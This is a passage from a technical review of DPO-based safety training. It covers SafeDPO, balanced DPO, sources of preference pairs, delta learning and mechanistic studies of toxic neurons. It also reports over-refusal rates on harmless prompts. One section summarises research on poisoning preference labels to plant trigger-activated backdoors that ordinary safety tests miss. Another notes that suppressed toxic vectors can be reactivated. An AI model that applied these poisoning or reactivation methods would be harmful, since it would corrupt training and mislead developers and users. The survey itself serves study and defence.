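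Luo and colleagues tested sharpness-aware training in a setup close to that of the original experiment, with the same Gemma model, benchmark and starting refusal rate. DPO lowered the refusal rate on training prompts by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 25.7 in the original, and CHES filtering again raised the rate. The benefit of filtering has therefore been more consistent than the size of the fall, which may depend heavily on training settings.

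Zhao and colleagues' results don't contradict the original finding. Every unsafe prompt in their data came with one safe and one unsafe response, so no pair contained two refusals of the same prompt.

### SafeDPO

SafeDPO changes the labels and, optionally, the loss. It starts from the RLHF objective but adds a strict condition that the model must never give an unsafe response. Kim and colleagues build this condition into the reward:

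r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if y is safe, and −∞ if y is unsafe

The optimal model then has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with r_c in place of r. Since exp(−∞) is zero, unsafe responses have zero probability. Among safe responses, the model still favours those with higher rewards. The derivation assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt, which is a mild condition because a refusal is nearly always possible.

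Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response with a finite reward always beats an unsafe one with a reward of −∞. Developers can therefore take ordinary helpfulness labels and correct them with a safety label for each response:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

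A labeller might prefer an explanation of how to pick a neighbour's lock over a refusal because the explanation is more helpful. SafeDPO reverses this preference, making the refusal y+ and the explanation y−. It needs no reward model, cost model or sampling during training.

Kim and colleagues also add a margin, Δ, to strengthen the contrast between safe and unsafe responses. If h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the loss is

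L = −log σ( u − (h− − h+) · Δ )

where u is the DPO logit. The margin applies only when y+ is safe and y− is unsafe. It changes the weight on such a pair's update from σ(−u) to σ(Δ − u). In the main experiments, Δ was 10 and β was 0.1. The weight therefore starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5, and falls to 0.5 only after the log-probability gap has widened by 100. Under ordinary DPO, the weight would by then be about 0.00005.

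With the margin, training keeps pushing down the probability of the unsafe response long after DPO would have nearly stopped. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a very large margin makes the method resemble unlikelihood training, which can ruin a model's text. They found that a margin (Δ) of 50 made answers less helpful, and they recommend values up to about 10.

They also prove that the margin does not change the optimal model. This offers limited reassurance in practice. Even without the margin, the loss on a safe-unsafe pair keeps falling as the gap grows without limit, so a real training run stops well before the optimum, and the margin affects where it stops. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety training, describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the original objective.

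### What makes SafeDPO work

Kim and colleagues measured harmlessness with a newer cost model than the one used for the earlier table. They scaled helpfulness so that the fine-tuned starting model scored 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scored 10.

| Training | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 10.00 |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 50.5% | 9.04 |
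| DPO on harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 1.04 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels, with a margin of 10 | 93.9% | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO, with a margin of 10 | 97.2% | 4.86 |

SafeDPO had a high harmless ratio even without a margin. Without the margin, its data differ from the second row's only in the swapped pairs. Most of the improvement must therefore come from pairs in which the unsafe answer was the more helpful one and training now lowers its probability.

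Kim and colleagues describe the margin's effect on other versions of DPO as modest, but the margin alone closed more than four fifths of the gap between DPO trained on harmlessness labels and SafeDPO.

SafeDPO also drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe. DPO on harmlessness labels keeps them, which trains the model to favour the milder of two harmful answers. Razin and colleagues found that pairs of two non-refusals lowered refusal rates, which suggests that keeping such pairs does some damage.

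SafeDPO also worked on models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, with harmless ratios between 95.5 and 97.9 per cent. GPT-4 judged 100 per cent of the main model's answers harmless. Five people labelled two answers to each of 100 test questions. They considered 94 per cent of SafeDPO's answers safe, up from 43 per cent for the starting model, but the share they considered helpful fell from 87 to 50 per cent.

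Much of that fall is intended. The annotators had instructions to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so a direct answer to a dangerous question could count as helpful. The automated judges gave more favourable results, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 partly confuses safety with helpfulness.

Zhao and colleagues found much smaller benefits when they used SafeDPO as a baseline. On StrongREJECT, it beat ordinary DPO by only 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. In their data, the safe response to every unsafe prompt was already labelled as preferred, so SafeDPO had no labels to swap on those prompts and the comparison mainly tested its margin. SafeDPO may add little for developers whose data is already labelled this way.

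SafeDPO also does not address the problem that Razin and colleagues found. When both responses in a pair are refusals, it leaves the pair unchanged and adds no margin, so its loss is the same as DPO's. The ideal model gives unsafe responses zero probability, but in practice a harmful answer outside the dataset can still become more likely.

Other methods limit the average harmfulness of a model's responses instead of forbidding unsafe ones. SACPO, for example, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. Liu and colleagues describe C-DPO, which adjusts the balance between the two goals during training, and ADPO, which generates harmful responses and trains the model to make them less likely. Such methods can be sensitive to how developers set the balance. When Kim and colleagues varied the constant that controls the balance in one such method, PeCAN, the harmless ratio ranged from 48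 to 91 per cent, and helpfulness from 5.35 down to 0.61.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request is safe by most of these measures but useless. Over-refusal is the tendency to refuse harmless requests, often because they contain alarming words. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill someone in a video game. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge and counted both full and partial refusals.

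| Training | Refusals of harmless prompts | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Compared with DPO on helpfulness labels, DPO on harmlessness labels gave harmless answers to 134 more of the 200 unsafe prompts and refused 10 more of the 250 harmless prompts. SafeDPO made the remaining 37 unsafe answers harmless but added 21 more unnecessary refusals. The move to SafeDPO therefore added many more unnecessary refusals per answer made harmless than the change of labels did.

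Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict rule against unsafe responses, which makes the model cautious in borderline cases. The large margin may also contribute, since it sharply lowers the probability of harmful answers and can also lower that of similar but harmless ones. The comparison doesn't include the model before DPO, so we can't tell how much it already over-refused.

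Whether 12.4 per cent is acceptable depends on how the model will be used. XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately confusing, so the rate on ordinary requests should be much lower.

### DPO against PPO on safety

PPO has one theoretical advantage for safety, which is that it isn't limited to the responses in a fixed set of pairs. If a harmful answer became common during training, PPO would sample it, and a good reward model would give it a low score. The advantage disappears if the reward model is poor.

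Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in a 2024 paper, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Razin and colleagues, citing this paper, say there is still considerable uncertainty about how methods like DPO affect a model.

A more recent point of comparison is SafeRLHF, which uses PPO with two learned models, one for reward and one for harm. Kim and colleagues trained it from the same starting model as their versions of DPO. Under the cost model used in the first comparison of labels, its harmless ratio was 91.3 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for DPO on harmlessness labels and 96.0 per cent for SafeDPO.

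That cost model closely resembles the one used to train SafeRLHF, so the result may overstate PPO's performance. SafeRLHF also scored highest for helpfulness under the matching reward model, but it no longer had a clear lead when Kim and colleagues used other judges. They interpret this as over-optimisation for a particular evaluator.

SafeRLHF had a higher average harmlessness score than SafeDPO (11.8 compared with 7.7), but a smaller share of its answers were harmless. This can happen when a method limits average harm, because very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

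PPO's lead over DPO was much smaller on XSTest, where SafeRLHF, which uses PPO, gave harmless answers to 169 unsafe prompts and DPO trained on harmlessness labels did so for 163. The human annotators judged 93 per cent of SafeRLHF's answers safe, compared with 94 per cent of SafeDPO's, and rated 50 per cent of each method's answers helpful.

These results suggest that PPO can be safer than plain DPO, but that better pairs can remove the difference. The comparison is not entirely fair to either method. SafeRLHF learned from helpfulness labels as well as safety labels, but Kim and colleagues had to reduce its batch size because of memory limits.

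Repeating DPO with fresh samples from the current model could give it some of PPO's advantage. After Llama's refusal rate had fallen to 33.4 per cent, for example, new pairs would have contained many harmful answers, and DPO could have trained the model to prefer refusals to them. But as the refusal rate rose, more of the new pairs would again contain two refusals, so developers would still need to filter the pairs.

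### Balanced DPO

Balanced DPO (B-DPO) gives the two responses in a pair different weights, depending on how closely the model associates each with the prompt. Zhao and colleagues call this association mutual information and estimate it as

I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y) is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions without the prompt, and H(y | x) is the average with it. The difference is large when the prompt makes these predictions much more certain. Mutual information is a property of a whole distribution, so an estimate for one response is only a rough guide.

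The researchers interpret a high value as a sign that the model understands a response well and may overfit to it. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they found that the two responses in a pair often had different values, and that for unsafe prompts the safe response tended to have the higher one.

To test whether this imbalance matters, they split the data at the median difference and ran ordinary DPO on each half. The less balanced half produced a wider reward margin between preferred and dispreferred responses, but a less safe model. For Mistral 7B, the more balanced half gave a StrongREJECT score 1.3 percentage points higher and an XSTest score 4 points higher. The XSTest difference is eight prompts, so this is weak evidence that imbalance is harmful, though it agrees with earlier evidence that a wider margin need not mean a better model.

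B-DPO replaces the DPO logit with

v = β · λ₊ · log(π_θ(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x)) − β · λ₋ · log(π_θ(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x))

If I₊ and I₋ are the estimates for the preferred and dispreferred responses, the weights are

λ₊ = 2 · I₋^α / (I₊^α + I₋^α) and λ₋ = 2 · I₊^α / (I₊^α + I₋^α)

The weights always add up to 2, and both equal 1 when the two estimates are the same. If I₊ is twice I₋ and α is 1.5, the value used in the experiments, then λ₊ is 0.52 and λ₋ is 1.48.

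Changing the logit also changes the overall size of the update. To correct for this, B-DPO multiplies the loss by σ(−u) / σ(−v), which training treats as a constant. The gradient then becomes

∇L = −β · σ(−u) · [ λ₊ · ∇log π_θ(y+ | x) − λ₋ · ∇log π_θ(y− | x) ]

This is the DPO gradient with its two halves weighted differently. In the example, training pushes y− down almost three times as hard as it pushes y+ up. Most remedies for displacement shift the balance towards y+ instead. According to Chen, Wu and colleagues' analysis, this imbalance makes it more likely that both responses lose probability. That may be acceptable when y− is a harmful answer and the model has many ways to refuse. When both responses are similar refusals, their estimates should be nearly equal and B-DPO behaves much like ordinary DPO, so it is unlikely to prevent the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed.

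On the two tests of unsafe prompts, with the same judge as before, B-DPO had the highest scores:

| Model | StrongREJECT: DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO | XSTest: DPO | SafeDPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 84.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% | 79.0% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.9% | 80.5% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% |

Of the methods tested, it also did best against two automated jailbreak attacks. Its scores on school mathematics stayed close to those of ordinary DPO, and the extra calculations before training added about 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour run.

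Qwen2's gain of 8 percentage points on StrongREJECT is probably inflated, because Zhao and colleagues compared values of α on that model using the same score they then reported. It is also unclear how much each part of the method contributes. For Qwen2, the new weights alone raised the score by 1.3 points and the correction factor alone by 2.5, which add up to less than half of the gain from using both.

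Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results do not show whether B-DPO refuses more harmless requests. A model that refused every prompt would score 100 per cent on both tests in the table.

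## How the choice of preference pairs affects safety

SafeDPO and CHES filtering both made models safer mainly by changing which pairs the models trained on or which response in a pair was labelled as preferred. Developers also choose where the responses come from. They can sample both from the model being trained, or take one or both from stronger models, weaker models or people. Models trained on the same prompts can differ widely in safety depending on this choice.

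### Seven sources of pairs for the same prompts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared seven ways of building preference pairs for 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF. They first fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran three passes of DPO with β = 0.1 and gave each model 100 harmful instructions from the widely used AdvBench collection. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

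The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Own" means the model being trained wrote the answer, and "ranked" means a reward model chose the best and worst answers.

| Source of pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, ranked | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
| Pool of 11 models, ranked | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
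| Pool of 6 similar-sized models, ranked | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-4o's answer over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger open model's answer over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Human-chosen answer over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

Training on pairs of the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, averaging 14 per cent. The three methods that always ranked an outside answer above the model's own gave the highest rates, averaging 54 to 57 per cent. The pattern was similar with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

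For each model, the average score over five general benchmarks varied by at most 2 percentage points with the choice of preference pairs. But those scores come from separate training runs on UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't show that the models in the table kept their general abilities. Some individual scores also changed much more than the averages. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on pairs in which GPT-4o's answer was the preferred one, compared with 47 per cent after training on the original pairs, but its TruthfulQA score was 11 points higher.

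The test used only 100 prompts, so the differences of 2 or 3 points between the models' own answers and the pool of 11 models are within the noise, but the difference between 29 and 66 per cent is clear. Wang and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of common refusal phrases. By that measure, the pool of 11 models was best or tied for best on every model, and the models' own answers gave an average attack success rate of 54 per cent.

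Wording probably explains much of the disagreement. In one example, a model trained on its own answers refused without the usual apology, calling the request "not appropriate for this platform". Still, the ranking of a model's own answers above the large pool depends on one judge and one threshold. There is no rate for the models before DPO, so we can't tell whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

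### Testing the shortcut explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of what makes it safe. When GPT-4o wrote every preferred response, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. It fell slowly when the preferred responses were the model's own. A linear classifier could also distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with almost no errors, but its scores for the best and worst of the model's own answers overlapped.

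A small change in style is enough to sharply reduce a preference pair's weight in the gradient. Suppose both responses have 150 tokens, and training raises the log probability of each token in y+ by 0.1 and lowers that of each token in y− by 0.1. The log-probability gap then widens by 30. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049 and the weight on the pair from 0.5 to 0.05. The model could then learn little more from the pair, even if it had not yet learned anything about harm.

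The classifier result is weaker evidence than it looks, because refusals and harmful answers also differ in content, so a good classifier should separate them even if the same person wrote both. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

The team also tried to remove the shortcut directly. When the training pairs preferred a human-chosen answer to the model's own, the attack success rate was 51 per cent. It was 49 per cent after the team matched the average lengths of the two kinds of response, 60 per cent after they removed stray formatting, and 53 per cent when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. No change lowered the rate by more than two percentage points, so if a surface feature is responsible, it is not any one of these three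 alone.

Another possible explanation is how the pairs were labelled. The three worst methods always labelled the outside answer as preferred, even if the model's own answer was a good refusal. The models had already been through safety fine-tuning, so many of their own answers may have been refusals, which DPO would have made less likely. In the other methods, a reward model or a person compared the two answers.

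The rows with human-chosen answers are consistent with this. The "human-chosen over own" pairs keep the preferred answers from the original pairs and replace only the dispreferred ones with the model's own. This change raised the average attack success rate from 26 to 57 per cent. A fair test would keep GPT-4o's answer and the model's own but use a reward model to choose the preferred one. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, but their full table of safety results does not include it.

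### Learning from the difference between two models

Delta learning, the method behind the Olmo 3 Think pairs, also uses fixed labels of this kind. The larger of two related models always writes the preferred response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference in quality between the two responses can improve a model even when the model already writes better answers than either of them.

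A simple experiment used the number of bold headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct originally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the count barely changed, at 6.1. DPO had pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two answers, far past the number of headings in either.

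Geng and colleagues took Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and trained it to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from the 1.5B version. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 pairs, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge. Model size was also a reasonable label for which answer was better, since it agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5 per cent of pairs.

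Preference pairs could harm the model when both answers were strong. When a 72B Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, the trained model ended up worse than it started. Both answers became less likely during training, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

The heading experiment also shows the risk. If the larger model differs from the smaller one in some consistent but irrelevant way, DPO may exaggerate that difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature of style predicts the label. If the preferred model's answers have the feature with probability p₊ and the other model's with probability p₋, and the two models write independently, the accuracy is

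1/2 + |p₊ − p₋| / 2

If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, differences in their style can reveal which response is preferred. When the first model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses and the second in 30 per cent, bullet points alone identify the preferred response 75 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because it has the same bias. With a large pool of models, the bias partly cancels, because the model that uses more bullet points writes the preferred response in some pairs and the rejected one in others.

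In one dataset of mathematical answers, a classifier that used only formatting features could tell perfectly which of two models wrote each response. Curci and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs from a pool of models ranked by a judge, and its average benchmark score rose by 4.8 points. The average fell by 0.1 points when they used new answers to the same prompts from fixed pairs of models. Across their experiments, models trained on fixed pairs learned much more easily to give the preferred response a higher implicit reward, but they scored worse on benchmarks. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than fixed pairs for three of the four models tested, but worse results than the judged data.

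This is hard to reconcile with the success of Geng and colleagues, who also matched the original preference data on OLMo 2 7B. The two teams trained mostly different models on answers from different generators, and neither result shows when delta learning works.

The formula helps to reconcile the fixed-pair results with *More is Less*. Two samples from one model have the same chance of showing any feature, so the accuracy is 50 per cent before a reward model chooses between them. The bias is largest for a fixed pair of different models and intermediate for a pool. Wang and colleagues found the same order for safety. Advice against mixing models and advice to use more of them can both be right, because the worst case is a dataset where responses from one source are always preferred.

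A model trained with DPO also does not necessarily learn the property that the developer had in mind. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes pairs of mathematical solutions with every combination of right and wrong answers. Training on each of the four combinations, even the one in which the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected answer was right, raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent. The gains are small, but they must have come largely from something other than correctness.

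### Safety after delta learning

Geng and colleagues tested their Tülu models on three sets of plainly unsafe prompts and three sets of jailbreaks. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Training pairs | General benchmarks | Refusal of unsafe prompts | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
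| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Refusals of plain requests hardly changed, but jailbreaks succeeded more often on all four trained models. The better a model did on general benchmarks, the less it resisted jailbreaks. With so few models, this pattern could be a coincidence, or pairs that change a model more may also undo more of its earlier safety training.

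The researchers suggest that the Qwen 3B pairs did the most damage because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with a resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Choosing the larger model's answer as the preferred one can then mean preferring a harmful answer to a refusal. But this can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, scoring 80.5 compared with 74.4, so delta learning should have made the trained model more resistant, but its score fell by 8 points.

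The original Tülu 3 pairs, which a judge labelled, also lowered resistance, so the problem isn't specific to delta learning. All four datasets use the same prompts, and Geng and colleagues suspect that too few of those prompts brought out useful differences in safety.

Olmo 3 provides similar evidence. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter checkpoints from each training stage, with a Claude model as the judge. The DPO stage raised the share of unsafe answers in both the Think and Instruct models. After supervised fine-tuning, Instruct gave unsafe answers to 3.0 per cent of SORRY-Bench prompts and 4.8 per cent of prompts from AILuminate, another safety benchmark. In the finished model, after DPO and reinforcement learning, the shares were 3.9 and 9.8 per cent.

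By contrast, the same Instruct model gained 0.4 points at the DPO stage on the safety score that Ettinger and colleagues used. The evaluations used different tests and judges, and the average can rise slightly even when a model gets worse on particular kinds of prompt. Only the Think pairs came entirely from one larger and one smaller model, so delta learning alone can't explain the increase in Instruct's unsafe answers.

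### On-policy and off-policy pairs

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), by Tajwar and colleagues, makes a general case for training on a model's own answers. It uses the term "mode-seeking" for both on-policy sampling and methods, such as DPO, that lower the probability of rejected responses. A mode-seeking objective concentrates probability on some of the good responses, whereas imitation spreads it over everything in the data. Developers usually want this concentration for refusals, because one reliable refusal is enough.

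On-policy sampling matters most for the dispreferred response. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer removes a real risk if the model often gives that answer. If the answer came from elsewhere and the model would almost never give it, lowering its probability does little to reduce harmful output and can produce the squeezing effect. On-policy sampling also makes wrong labels more harmful, because when a refusal is mislabelled as dispreferred, the update suppresses a refusal that the model actually uses.

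In *More is Less*, the effect of on-policy responses, which come from the model itself, depended on their role in the pair. The average attack success rate was 14 per cent when both responses were on-policy and 26 per cent for the original pairs, in which neither was. The results were worst when only the dispreferred response was on-policy. Training on such pairs lowers the probability of text the model tends to write and raises that of text it would rarely write, so much of the lost probability may go to text in neither response.

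Sampling preference pairs from the model itself helps when the two answers in a pair differ in safety. On-policy pairs reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but most of those pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues sampled several answers from models that had only been through fine-tuning and paired the best with the worst, which made it more likely that one was safe and the other was not.

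On-policy answers can also be useful without labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues extend ComPO, their method for learning from similar pairs, with a version that uses samples from the current model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model and reduces the size of its updates accordingly. The preferences still come from a fixed dataset. The estimate measures how far the model has moved but not whether the change is harmful, because the samples are not labelled for safety.

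### Pairs that are too similar or too easy to separate

Razin and colleagues found that similar responses cause harm, and Wang and colleagues found harm when responses were too easy to tell apart. Both findings can hold because they concern different properties. A CHES score describes a single pair and depends on how the model represents the two responses. A classifier learns one rule that separates preferred from dispreferred responses across a whole dataset, and that rule may concern style.

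A pair can therefore have both faults. If GPT-4o refuses a request politely and the model in training refuses it bluntly, the content is almost the same, but the style reveals which model wrote each response. The table sets out expectations, not measurements, for four cases.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Similar in content | Source visible from style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | Model's own refusal | yes | no |
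| GPT-4o's refusal | Model's own refusal | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o's refusal | Model's own harmful answer | no | yes |
| Model's own refusal | Model's own harmful answer | no | no |

Only the last kind of pair should avoid both problems. Its two responses differ in whether they help with the dangerous request, but not systematically in who wrote them. A classifier could still tell them apart by their content, which is the difference the model should learn.

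Razin and colleagues' filtered pairs come closest to this, since they were on-policy and the filter favoured pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal. But Razin and colleagues did not measure how well style predicted the labels, and Wang and colleagues did not measure CHES scores, so neither study tests the two conditions together.

A direct test would score the same pairs in both ways, using a style-only classifier, and train a separate model on each of the four combinations. General measures of text similarity are no substitute. In Geng and colleagues' four datasets, the average similarity between paired responses, measured with an OpenAI embedding model, varied only from 0.112 to 0.117, yet resistance to jailbreaks after training ranged from 74.7 to 89.2.

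Even ideal pairs for harmful prompts can't teach a model when to help, so developers also need pairs for harmless prompts. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that DPO with two different constructions of harmless pairs moved models in opposite directions. Two Llama runs with the same construction also had very different results. One refused 94.9 per cent of harmful prompts but scored 29.5 on harmless ones, while the other refused 89.3 per cent and scored 74.8. *More is Less* reports no test on harmless prompts, so some of its safest models may refuse too often.

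### Mislabelled and deliberately corrupted pairs

Delta learning works with many wrong labels, at least for general ability, since its size rule and GPT-4o give different labels to about a fifth of pairs. DPO can tolerate such errors if they are random. Suppose everyone would prefer y+, but 5 per cent of labels are reversed by accident. Under Chen, Malladi and colleagues' formula for perfect training, the log-probability gap should widen by about 29 when β is 0.1. With 20 per cent reversed, it should widen by about 14, which still favours the better response.

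This calculation assumes that errors fall evenly across similar pairs, but an attacker who controls some of the labels can concentrate the errors. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this on three 7-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data. When they chose pairs for maximum effect, corrupting well under 1 per cent of the dataset was enough to make a model harmful. They had to corrupt several times as many pairs when they chose them at random.

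Those figures are for backdoors, in which the model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A backdoor needs few corrupted labels because prompts with the trigger are rare in the dataset, and almost all of their labels are corrupted. Ordinary safety tests would miss the problem, since their prompts don't contain the trigger. Making a model harmful on all prompts required corrupting a large share of the labels, so ordinary labelling mistakes are unlikely to do it.

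Pathmanathan and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on PPO, where a backdoor needed at least 4 per cent of the data. This suggests that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, although the numbers come from separate studies. They also cite two kinds of defence: differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example, and checks for labels that disagree with those on similar examples.

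Training for more passes or with a smaller β made the attack more effective. A larger β therefore offers some protection, but it also reduces how much the model learns from correct labels.

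## What DPO changes inside the model, and how well safety holds under attack

DPO can make a model less likely to produce harmful text without removing its ability to do so. Two studies compared models' components before and after DPO and found that those that promote offensive language had hardly changed. An attacker may then only need to restore a behaviour that training suppressed, which is easier than teaching a new one.

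### How an MLP layer writes to the running state

The language models in these studies are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes its logits from the residual stream.

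An MLP consists of many neurons, each with a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the residual stream, neuron i has the activation

mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

and the MLP adds m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … to the residual stream. In GPT-2, the function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. Newer models calculate the activation differently, but they also add a weighted sum of value vectors.

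A neuron raises a token's logit when mᵢvᵢ has a positive dot product with the token's output vector. Researchers can therefore list the tokens that a value vector promotes, and for some vectors most of those tokens are swear words.

Training can nearly turn off such a neuron without changing its key or value vector. Suppose the key vector is (2, −1) and the residual stream is (1, 1). The dot product is 1, and the activation in GPT-2 is 0.84. If earlier layers change slightly and produce (0.8, 1.7) instead, the dot product is −0.1 and the activation is −0.05, so the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

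### Toxic vectors that stayed in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found this kind of bypass in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream, to tell toxic comments from others. The probe was 94 per cent accurate, and its weights give a direction in the stream that represents toxicity. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. The vectors they list promote insults, swear words and sexual terms.

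They tested whether these vectors matter by subtracting one from the final residual stream while the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

The DPO training set contained 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred response in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the dispreferred response was one steered towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3, so the model still wrote fluently.

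Every parameter tensor, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic vectors were activated less, however, because many tiny changes across the layers had moved the residual stream away from the regions that trigger them. Lee and colleagues also made the model toxic again by reactivating these vectors.

### Small shifts across the whole network

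Even if toxic neurons become less active after DPO, that may not be why the text becomes less toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* using activation patching on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They ran the original model with the activations of chosen neurons fixed at their average values after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. If toxicity then falls as much as it does under DPO, the changes in those activations are enough to produce the effect.

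The table gives toxicity scores from an automated classifier. The toxic neurons are the 256 whose value vectors lie closest to the toxicity direction.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Original with toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
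| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

DPO cut toxicity by roughly half or more in every model, but the toxic neurons account for little of the reduction. Their share is largest in GPT-2, the only model that Lee and colleagues studied.

The rest comes from small shifts in the activations of nearly all MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. The total decrease and the total increase were both large, and the improvement came from the difference between them.

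Yang, Sondej and colleagues divide the helpful neurons into four groups by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The shifts in the table are invented examples for a value vector of length 1, but the shares are measured.

| Value vector points | Example activation, before and after | Amount written towards toxicity | Share in Llama-3.1-8B | Share in GPT-2 |
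|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | 0.50 to 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.45 | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| towards toxicity | −0.05 to −0.10 | −0.05 to −0.10 | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| away from toxicity | 0.50 to 0.55 | −0.50 to −0.55 | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| away from toxicity | −0.10 to −0.05 | 0.10 to 0.05 | 25.5% | 50.9% |

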